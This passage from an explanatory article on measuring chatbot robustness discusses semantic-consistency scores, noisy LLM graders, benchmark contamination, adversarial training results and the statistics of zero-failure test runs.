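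A proper baseline would not be expensive. Different people would answer the clean and perturbed versions of each question, so that nobody could remember the first version. Another group would also answer the clean version, to measure how much people ordinarily disagree. *Sense and Sensitivity* came close to this with its ten physicians, but it did not repeat the original messages.

### Different words, same answer

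Multiple-choice answers are easy to compare, but most people want a chatbot to answer in sentences, which are harder to compare. For example, "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" should count as the same answer, even though most of the words differ.

A *semantic-consistency score* compares every pair of answers to the same question:

consistency = pairs with the same meaning / all pairs

If a chatbot answers "Paris" in three different ways and "Lyon" once, its four answers form six pairs, three of which agree. Its consistency is 50% when measured by pairs, but 75% when measured by the share of answers that match the most common one. Researchers should therefore say which measure they are reporting.

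A program has to decide which pairs of answers agree, and some methods do this much better than others. *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency* (2022) had three volunteers label 903 pairs to test several methods. *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance* (2025) did the same with 100 pairs per volunteer. Checking whether one answer follows from the other had a correlation of 0.73 with human judgement, compared with 0.55 for a program trained to recognize paraphrases and 0.26 for word overlap. Even a correlation of 0.73 leaves nearly half of the variation in human judgements unexplained.

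The other common approach is to have a language model grade each answer, but graders also make mistakes, which can look like flips. When Liu and colleagues checked a model that recorded what personal information users had revealed, they found 21 errors in 540 judgements, or 3.9%. If a grader made independent errors at that rate, it would give different verdicts on two equally good answers about 7.5% of the time (2 × 0.039 × 0.961).

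A grader's verdicts can also change with the wording of its instructions. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gave model graders instructions that differed in wording but had an average similarity score of 0.93. Human reviewers considered the versions equivalent, yet the graders' verdicts agreed poorly across them. No style of instruction consistently improved agreement.

Testers can measure this problem by grading the same replies twice, once with reworded instructions. The disagreement between the two rounds measures the grader's noise, much as a second clean run measures the chatbot's. A person should also check a sample of the replies whose verdict changed, since those count as flips.

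Some replies contain no answer to compare, so Faghih and colleagues graded factual answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. This grading greatly affects how inconsistent a model appears. On SimpleQA, the small model Qwen3-1.7B answered only 1.1% of the original questions correctly, but for 21.8% of questions, its grade on the original wording differed from its most common grade across the paraphrases. Nearly all of these differences must be switches between answering incorrectly and not answering.

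The three grades also change how well one of the team's remedies appears to work. The team had seven models paraphrase each question before answering it and reports that six of them improved, because they gave more correct answers. For GPT-3.5, correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but incorrect ones rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. GPT-4o, the exception, gave fewer correct answers, but it also attempted fewer questions, and the share of its attempts that were correct rose from 45% to 49%. A user who can't check the answers might prefer GPT-4o's result.

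Testers should put replies that ask for clarification in a separate category. If a perturbation has deleted the name of a drug, the chatbot should ask which drug the user means, and a confident answer is a failure. If the name only has two letters swapped, asking takes some of the user's time but does much less harm than advice about the wrong drug. Testers can count how often the chatbot asks in each condition, supply the missing detail, and then grade the final answer. They can't tell caution from confusion if the test forces the chatbot to choose an answer immediately.

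### Tests that go out of date

Companies can replace the model behind a chatbot without changing the product's name. If a tester runs the clean questions in January and the misspelt ones in June, an update in between may look like an effect of the typos. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* tested a model over the internet and avoided this problem by collecting new answers to both the clean and the noisy text. The 19,000 requests cost $0.31, though sending them to a leading chatbot would cost much more.

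Public questions can also end up in a model's training data. AdvGLUE's makers published 10% of their benchmark in 2021 and kept the rest hidden. On four of the five tasks, the 2023 ChatGPT test has exactly as many questions as the published part, so ChatGPT was probably tested on public questions, though they may have been published too recently to be in its training data.

Hiding the questions doesn't stop a company from training on the same kinds of perturbation. Such training would be welcome if it also taught the model to handle unfamiliar perturbations, but the evidence on that is mixed. The AdvGLUE paper tested a method called FreeLB, which during training makes small changes to the numbers that represent words. RoBERTa's average score rose only from 50.2% to 50.5%. Its accuracy on CheckList's human-written items rose from 37.8% to 66.9%, but its accuracy on typos fell from 57.2% to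 53.2%. Another method, SMART, raised RoBERTa's average by 3.5 points but lowered BERT's by 3.4.

Variety in the training data seems to help. Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, trained copies of Mistral-7B on messages that customers had sent to human agents, then tested how well the copies recognized what people wanted in messages to a chatbot, which were less polite and less grammatical. Rewriting all the training messages in a blunt, ungrammatical style, which should have suited the test, lowered accuracy by 2.6%. Combining the original, blunt and formal versions raised it by 2.9%, though the combined set was also three times as large, which may account for some of the gain. Rewriting the chatbot messages to look more like the training data lowered accuracy by 1.9%, perhaps because the rewriting lost some of the meaning.

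Gains from training only on clean examples can disappear when the input is noisy. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, training the model Laya this way put it 2.3 points ahead of a competitor on clean Portuguese messages and 1.2 points ahead on clean English ones. With noise added, Laya ranged from 0.5 points ahead to 2.7 points behind.

To find out whether a model has learned more than a list of known perturbations, testers need to hold back an entire kind of perturbation from training, not just some questions. For instance, they could train a model on swapped letters and test it on missing words. Outsiders can't be sure what a commercial chatbot's training included, so they have to keep inventing new perturbations.

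### What 1,000 trials without a failure prove

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 questions at random, adds random typos to each, and finds no failures. The failure rate need not be zero. If it is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^1000. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) = 0.3%

The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.3%. When there are no failures, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. A single failure would raise it to about 0.47%.

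A failure rate of 0.3% may be fine for one person, but it could mean 3,000 failures a day for a service that answers a million questions daily. The 0.3% limit also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it misses one in five, the limit rises to almost 0.4%.

The trials also have to be independent. If a model tends to fail on particular questions whatever the typo, adding 100 different typos to each of 10 questions is closer to running 10 trials than 1,000. If the model doesn't fail on any of the 10, that only shows that it tends to fail on less than about 26% of questions.

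Each test's result applies only to inputs drawn in the same way. Testing a chatbot on a thousand English exam questions with one typo each doesn't show for certain how it will handle Hindi, medical messages or heavier typos, or how next month's version will perform.

Passing a test with random typos doesn't rule out a harmful typo that somebody could find by searching. If one set of typos in 10,000 makes a chatbot fail, 1,000 random trials will miss it about 90% of the time. Gan and colleagues searched using only ordinary slips, such as hitting a neighbouring key or typing a letter twice, so the most harmful typos can look just like everyday mistakes.

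There are soon too many possible changes to a sentence to test them all. A sentence with 50 letters has 1,250 versions with one wrong letter and about 90 billion with four. Mathematical methods can sometimes guarantee that no change within a fixed set will alter a model's answer. But according to the AdvGLUE paper, one such method depends on strong assumptions about how the model is built and is hard to adapt to modern language models. Another covers only word replacements from a list of synonyms prepared in advance, which is hard to make complete.
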